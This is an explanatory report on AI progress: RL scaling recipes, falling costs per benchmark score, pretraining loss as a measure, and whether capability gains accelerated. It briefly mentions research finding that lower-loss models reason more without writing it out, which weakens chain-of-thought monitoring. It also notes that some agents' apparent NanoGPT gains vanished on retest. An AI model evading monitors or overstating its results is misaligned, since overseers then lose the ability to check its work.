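Khatri and colleagues provide better evidence on how much recipes matter, because they varied one part of the training at a time. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Most trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each of 1,000 other problems from the same collection 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct attempts.

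They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The middle of such a curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so OpenAI's o1 chart could show the middle of one.

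Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three runs of the same recipe differed by only about 2 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of loss function, which determines how rewards change the model's parameters, also affected the ceiling. Several other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

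A recipe with a lower ceiling can look better in a short experiment. The next table illustrates this with two invented recipes that have the ceilings above. Both start at 20% and have B = 1, but the first reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours and the second after 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Recipe with a 52% ceiling | Recipe with a 61% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 43% |
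| 16,000 | 50% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 60% |

A developer who stopped at 4,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. An outsider who saw only the first recipe's results would conclude that RL had stopped producing gains, even though switching recipes would have added 8 points at 100,000 hours.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, whose estimated ceiling was higher than those of four published recipes. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but doubling compute is a short extrapolation, especially late in training. With the second invented recipe, doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only about 1 point, so a forecast of no change would also have been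 close.

The ceiling also depends on the model that RL starts from. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model trained with the same recipe, beat the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing longer reasoning during training slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Gains from RL therefore depend partly on pretraining and inference, and the rate at which one of the three can substitute for another is unlikely to stay the same across generations.

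All of these curves describe a fixed model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. A developer with more problems, or harder ones, might reach a higher ceiling. The test problems also resembled the training problems, and in some runs the pass rate kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped rising. Khatri and colleagues leave open how RL scales with the amount of pretraining and the number of problems. Work on recipes has continued, including *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which is about how best to divide the compute that RL uses to generate attempts.

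### The falling price of a fixed score

While developers were paying more for the best scores, the cost of matching old ones fell sharply. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, gives an example. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. The cost fell roughly 80-fold per year, far faster than average. The cost of achieving a given score usually falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold per year, and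 the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

Costs also fell at different rates on different tests, by 7- to 10-fold per year on games and 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics problems. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath barely changed for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

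At 13-fold per year, the thousandfold saving that Ord expected to take five years would take about 2.7 years. This is only a rough check, because Roodman's benchmarks differ from ARC-AGI, but it suggests the fourfold rate was too low.

These prices, however, can fall without any technical progress. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money. The size of the fall also depends heavily on what one measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price per token for a given quality only about halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination changed that estimate by 0.49 log points per year but hardly changed the ranking of models.

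Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. If the price per token halves but a model writes twice as many tokens, the customer pays the same. Roodman found a much faster fall in price, which may partly reflect the method of always picking the cheapest model that reaches the score. A customer who keeps switching to the newest model, which writes the most tokens, won't get that saving.

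### Comparing curves instead of scores

The best score can become more expensive while every fixed score becomes cheaper. In this invented example, a developer tests two generations at three levels of spending:

| Cost per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20% | 40% |
| $1 | 40% | 60% |
| $10 | 60% | 80% |

Suppose that the developer announced a score of 40% for the old model at $1 per task and 80% for the new model at $10. At $1 per task, the new model scores 60%, so 20 points of the gain came at equal cost and the other 20 came from spending more. The new model can also reach 40% for 10 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same combination in real benchmark data. Much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models, while the price of a given score on frontier models fell about five- to tenfold per year.

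Each column of the table is a cost–score curve. Comparing whole curves shows whether a new generation is better for the same money, and whether the advantage grows or disappears at higher spending. For questions about returns to training compute, it is better to measure the computation used per task in tokens or FLOP than in dollars, because a price cut moves the dollar curve even if the model hasn't changed.

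Developers already offer the reasoning-effort settings needed to draw such curves. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol could be reported as 10 or 55 points, depending on Astra's reasoning effort.

The names of the settings can also mislead. *Work smart more than hard, to expand the pareto frontier*, a LessWrong post, plots scores against tokens for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on 113 long tasks. The two models seemed to lie on similar curves, but at its higher settings GPT-5.5 wrote fewer tokens and scored lower. Comparing the models at their top settings would make Fable 5 look more capable, even though much of the difference came from how long each model worked. Both curves levelled off at around 70%, so extra tokens would not have solved the remaining tasks. Such curves are expensive to draw. Each point here averaged four passes through the tasks,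 at about $700 per pass.

A curve can also show which setting is cheapest for a particular job. *Cost-of-Pass* proposes measuring the expected cost of a correct answer. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. In the invented example, the new model's expected cost per correct answer is 25 cents at the lowest setting and $12.50 at the highest. Someone who can easily check answers is therefore better off using the lowest setting and retrying after a failure, while someone who can't may prefer to pay for the highest setting's 80% success rate. The calculation also fails for problems the model can never solve, because retrying won't help.

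METR has used curves of this kind to compare AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two regular contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents the same problem and recorded their improvement against total spending, including the cost of their experiments. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which its curve meets the human one. The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget.

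Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it vanished when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The models' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's estimated human rate, spending $3,000 yields an improvement of about 1.2%. The gain between model generations was therefore small, and it soon levelled off with further spending. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach the same improvements for less money, but METR doubts that they would raise the largest improvement the agents could reach.

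## What does pretraining loss show that benchmark scores do not?

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so it can separate progress in pretraining from the later training and longer reasoning that also raise benchmark scores. Outsiders had almost no loss figures for leading models until OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic replied with a loss curve on 4 December. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, but indices of ability such as the ECI did not start rising faster at the same time. Some models with nearly equal loss also differ widely in ability, so loss can't replace benchmarks.

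### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. The figures cover base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data.

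Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the true tokens. If a model gives three true tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a good predictor can also be used to make files smaller. If the model gave a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of about 0.1% takes ten. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses from Pachocki's post, and the table converts some of them into typical probabilities and file sizes.

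| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token | A million tokens, compressed | What Pachocki links it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 179 kB | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | 164 kB | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 137 kB | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.69 | 50% | 124 kB | Further transformative abilities, which he expects between 0.68 and 0.70 |

Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from this one process, so the pace of progress in compression is the key to understanding advances in AI. The idea is plausible for code, because a model has to work out what a function should do to predict its body from its name and the comments above it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is fascinated by how well the loss still matches the performance users perceive.

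The evidence for a close link is weaker than the table may suggest. Loss and ability both improved between 2022 and 2026, as almost any two measures of AI progress would have, and Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki did state his expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "transformative" is too vague to test precisely.

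Loss has some practical advantages over benchmarks. A model can't reach a perfect score on loss and leave no room for its successor to improve, as happened on GPQA Diamond. Every token also gives a graded result, so 100,000 tokens of code carry much more information than 198 questions marked right or wrong. Because the loss doesn't depend on RL, developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes in Anthropic's reply.

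Pachocki admits that pretraining loss has four limits as a measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between developers, they don't correspond to any particular test of what a model can do, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The last limit matters most for estimating the return to scaling.

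### The change of pace in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots the losses from the post against release dates, leaving out a model that OpenAI has not released, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before it and by about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

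The sevenfold figure is less certain than the fact that the pace changed. It is the later rate of decline divided by the earlier one, which is so small that a slight change in it makes a large difference. If the loss had fallen by 0.032 per year before the break, the later pace would be 4.9 times as fast, and if it had fallen by 0.012, 13 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The later trend line also covers less than a year of releases.

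Loss fell unevenly over the period covered by the earlier line. Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, the unusually large model of February 2025, which had a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss, and loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the steep fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier.

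Counting only new records gives a milder acceleration. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best loss fell from 0.91 to 0.876 in 23 months, or about 0.018 per year. OpenAI had reached 0.76 by the time of Pachocki's post, 21 months after GPT-4.5, so the best loss fell by at least 0.067 per year, which is still nearly four times as fast.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One explanation is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR considers this likely at Anthropic, where it attributed perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in benchmark progress to AI, with much uncertainty. But that estimate concerns another company and another measure. The timing also suggests that AI assistance explains the later part of the fall in loss better than its beginning. A model released in February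 or March 2026 must have begun training in 2025, and the research behind it must have come even earlier, when AI agents were much weaker. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki looks to 2027 for a possible avalanche of advances in pretraining, with AI contributing.

A second explanation, which requires no help from AI, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. gw (2026) argues for it in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had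 time for at least one more scale-up. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis that others have to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

The account fits what was already known about OpenAI. Employees complained in 2024 that Orion was a disappointment, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The account also implies that the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used its saved-up research and spare compute. If AI-assisted research caused the fast decline, the decline could instead continue or accelerate. Results from later models are needed to tell which explanation is right.

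Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), now allows a partial test. If a two-year stall at OpenAI caused the break, a company that didn't stall should show a smaller one. Techkoll reports that METR came to roughly that conclusion when it updated its analysis after seeing Anthropic's curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This supports gw's account of the difference between the two companies, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster too. Something that affected both companies, such as larger data centres or AI-assisted research, may have added to the catch-up.

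The third possibility is that the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could be the cause. OpenAI changed to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary at GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 per GPT-4 token, an improvement over GPT-4 of 0.051 instead of 0.006.

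In that case, the loss would not have shown real progress in 2024, the earlier line would be too flat, and the break would look sharper than it was. But a change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in a way that lowered the loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Random error probably did not cause the break, because every model predicted the same code, and an unusually hard file would raise all their losses together. A more serious problem is that the code may be unrepresentative. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text. Patel and Han avoided using loss in their experiments for this reason. Publishing losses on several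 kinds of text would show how much of the fall is specific to code.

### From loss over time to the return on compute

Raschka takes OpenAI's graph as evidence that pretraining is not reaching a plateau. This is right in that the loss is still falling quickly. But the graph doesn't show that the return to scaling has held up, because its horizontal axis shows dates, not compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis.

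Two hypothetical developers each lower their pretraining loss by 0.10 in a year, so their graphs of loss over time look identical. If the first increased its compute tenfold, its loss fell by 0.10 per tenfold increase in compute. If the second only doubled its compute, its loss fell at a rate of 0.33 per tenfold increase. If the second developer also improved its data, 0.33 would overstate what compute alone achieved.

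A flat stretch in loss is equally ambiguous. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but by tmychow's estimate GPT-4o was several times smaller. Matching the loss of a larger predecessor suggests that the developer improved its training methods and used the gains to cut costs rather than loss. This progress looks like stagnation when loss is plotted against time, but on a plot against compute, GPT-4o would probably appear to the left of GPT-4 at about the same height.

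Not knowing the loss floor makes the problem worse. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, each tenfold increase in compute removed about a third of the loss above the floor. If the same rate holds for OpenAI's code, the next table shows how much effective compute had to rise for the loss to fall from 0.90, roughly its level before the acceleration, to 0.76. The last column shows the increase needed for a further fall to 0.69.

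| Assumed floor | Effective compute for 0.90 → 0.76 | Further increase for 0.76 → 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6× | 3× |
| 0.50 | 11× | 6× |
| 0.60 | 34× | 25× |
| 0.65 | 98× | 290× |

OpenAI could reach Pachocki's next range of losses with a modest scale-up if the floor is 0.40, but it would need almost 300 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.65. Outsiders can't determine from the existing points which row is closest, because Pachocki gave no compute figures for them.

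The table allows a rough check of gw's explanation. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, two years of saved-up research would make training eight times as efficient. With a training run ten times larger, effective compute would rise 80-fold, more than the first three rows require and close to the fourth. An ordinary catch-up could therefore be large enough to explain the fall. The check assumes that OpenAI had not already used those two years of efficiency gains in its smaller models, and it takes the slope of the curve from much older models trained on general text.

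### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. The main evidence is that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The loss alone would have shown almost no progress in the eight months between the first and the last, although ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

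OpenAI's models differ even more. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four models at predicting code, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Kaplan concludes that large-scale RL greatly increased ability while hardly changing the loss. However, the scores don't isolate the effect of RL training, because o1 and o3 also write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The AECI includes any gain from this reasoning, but pretraining loss does not. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce the loss a model achieves.

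Pretraining loss and benchmark scores together can show roughly where a gain came from. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. If better pretraining caused that whole rise, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would be worth less than one point at the same rate. At least 21 of o3's 22 extra points would then have come from something other than pretraining. If GPT-4.5 also had better post-training than GPT-4o, the share due to pretraining would be even smaller. Benchmark scores alone would show only that o3 was much better than GPT-4o.

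Kaplan chose these few cases to make a point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect more systematically in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores rose over time 52% as fast as the best score among all the downloadable reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best score rises by 10 points in a year, models with no improvement in loss would still gain about 5. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code may not matter much for this question. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading commercial models, whose developers can spend far more on RL.

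Loss can also change without any change in ability. Kaplan warns that a developer can shift its loss figure by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give a probability of zero to some tokens that appear in the text. Even if a model gives only one token in a thousand a probability of one in ten billion, those tokens add 0.023 to its average loss, slightly more than OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026.

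Nobody can rank OpenAI against Anthropic by their published losses, because each company used its own code and units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that differences between tokenizers would distort a ranking. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily make a shared test set, which would solve part of the problem. A developer whose training data happened to resemble the test would still have an advantage.

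### Why the capability indices did not break trend

The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 suggested that a fall of 0.028 in loss corresponded to a gain of up to 10 points. At that rate, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have produced a gain of up to 50 points, but no such gain occurred. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI, although it would have expected one if loss even partly reflects intelligence.

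If ability depended on loss alone, the two trends would be very hard to reconcile. The loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026. For the indices to keep rising at their old pace, each further reduction in loss would have had to add only a seventh as much to ability, starting at almost exactly the same time. Reductions in loss can become less valuable, as Ord's example of the endless nursery rhymes shows, but such a sudden drop in their value just then would be a strange coincidence.

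Loss and benchmark scores also diverged earlier, in the opposite direction. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when its loss was nearly flat. For Anthropic's models, the corresponding change came in late 2025. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of RL and more inference compute. These changes would not appear in the loss.

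On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers proposed an explanation that covers both periods. Their note, which Techkoll describes, treats ability as depending on both how well the base model predicts, which loss measures, and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example by planning, checking its work and trying again. The ECI and the MCI both let models use many tokens, so using them better can raise the indices even when the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of tokens in some years and mostly from better prediction in others, the loss could break trend while the indices did not.

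Invented numbers show how this could work:

| | Points from better prediction | Points from better use of tokens | Total rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year when loss is nearly flat | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| A year when loss falls quickly | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The index rises by the same amount in both years, although the contribution from better prediction more than quadruples. The explanation therefore requires progress in using tokens to slow down at about the same time. That might happen if a developer moved staff and compute from RL to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from RL had run out, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show either.

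METR presents the idea as a possible explanation, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides some support for the first part, with evidence that models built on base models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. If METR is right, tests that allow very few output tokens should show a clear acceleration in 2026, and the gap between a model's results with few and many tokens should have grown more slowly than before.

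The indices may instead have missed a real acceleration. They depend on tests that the newest models have nearly solved, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November report that model capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Only a few models have been released since February 2026, so an ordinary error of two or three points in each score could hide a moderate change of pace, though probably not one as large as the change in loss.

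## Have benchmark gains sped up, and what does that imply for forecasts?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, and Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. Most of the evidence for this acceleration comes from mathematics and programming. Faster yearly gains don't show that compute produces more improvement than it used to. Forecasts based on the new pace depend on what caused it and how quickly compute keeps growing.

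### The change of pace in 2024

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of the best ECI score and found one in April 2024. The score had risen by about 8 points per year before then and about 15 points per year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, with the break in October 2024.

The rates mentioned earlier, 6 points per year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, come from a later analysis by Epoch AI with data from September 2026. Epoch fitted a separate line to each type, using only the models that had set a record for that type. These were ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

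The 6-point figure is an average of two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year after that. Non-reasoning models gained almost nothing in the first year and 11 points in the second, nearly as fast as reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, so measurement error may partly explain the flat year. But the pattern is consistent with the April 2024 break, which came five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration, but something else seems to have started it.

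### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. It used four measures of progress:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the data began in March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from FrontierMath, the OTIS Mock AIME and other tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems

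Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of pace |
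| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Adding constants to a curve usually improves its fit to past data, even if it makes the forecasts worse. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later data left out of the fit, a method called expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of the next six months and measured the error. It then repeated the process, adding one more model to the fit each time, until the data ran out.

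Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also ran the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models. It left out single models or blocks of days to check whether a curve had ranked first by chance, and the main conclusions held.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

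WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

The three positive results are less independent than they look, because they all come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use RL. The mathematics index also shares some of its tests with the ECI. The separate trend line for reasoning models benefits from hindsight, because those models did not exist in June 2024 and nobody could have fitted one then. The study is good evidence that progress sped up on tasks with checkable answers, but one measure with a short history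 is too little to show whether it sped up elsewhere.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. It estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, at about 50 minutes. By November 2026 the usual figure was a doubling every four months, which is 1.75 times as fast. Newsroom America reports this as the pace before METR's latest update.

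METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, it did not retest models from before 2023, so a trend line through the whole period must combine older estimates from the previous set with newer estimates from the expanded one.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results agree with Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check, although the update measured how well models did these tasks, not how quickly they had been improving at them.

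### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an unusually detailed investigation of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

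The main public evidence is the AECI, which covers public models and ones Anthropic has not released. The best AECI score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method: other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4 figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

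METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively credits 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check that explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had seen data on pretraining, RL, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so outsiders have only METR's conclusion that it found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

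The redacted evidence may not have been decisive either. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because its staff saw the data and could publish their main conclusions freely. But the 80% figure is a judgement that nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce.

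### Reinforcement learning or AI-assisted research?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, suggesting that large-scale RL caused both it and OpenAI's earlier one. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, the best score in the industry should instead now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024.

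Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The table uses only the first and last model of each period, so the rates are approximate.

| Developer | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
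| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The scores support nostalgebraist's view of the timing. Anthropic had gained about 11 points per year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, so its pace hardly changed in 2024. The scores fit less well with the idea of two similar doublings, because OpenAI's pace far more than doubled while Anthropic's rose by about 70%.

Anthropic's later rate also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. If the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is 16 points per year instead of 22. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when the Mythos class arrived, and no other change of pace. But Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

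Growth across the whole industry can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold per year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of total revenue rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. Similarly, the best ECI score starts to rise faster when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

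METR and nostalgebraist partly agree about late 2025, since both think that factors other than AI contributed then. They disagree about why Anthropic was still improving so quickly a year later. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Popst also points out that ECI scores began rising faster at least 18 months before AI tools could have helped researchers much. This is a strong objection to crediting AI with the 2024 acceleration, but it doesn't apply to 2026, when the tools were far better.

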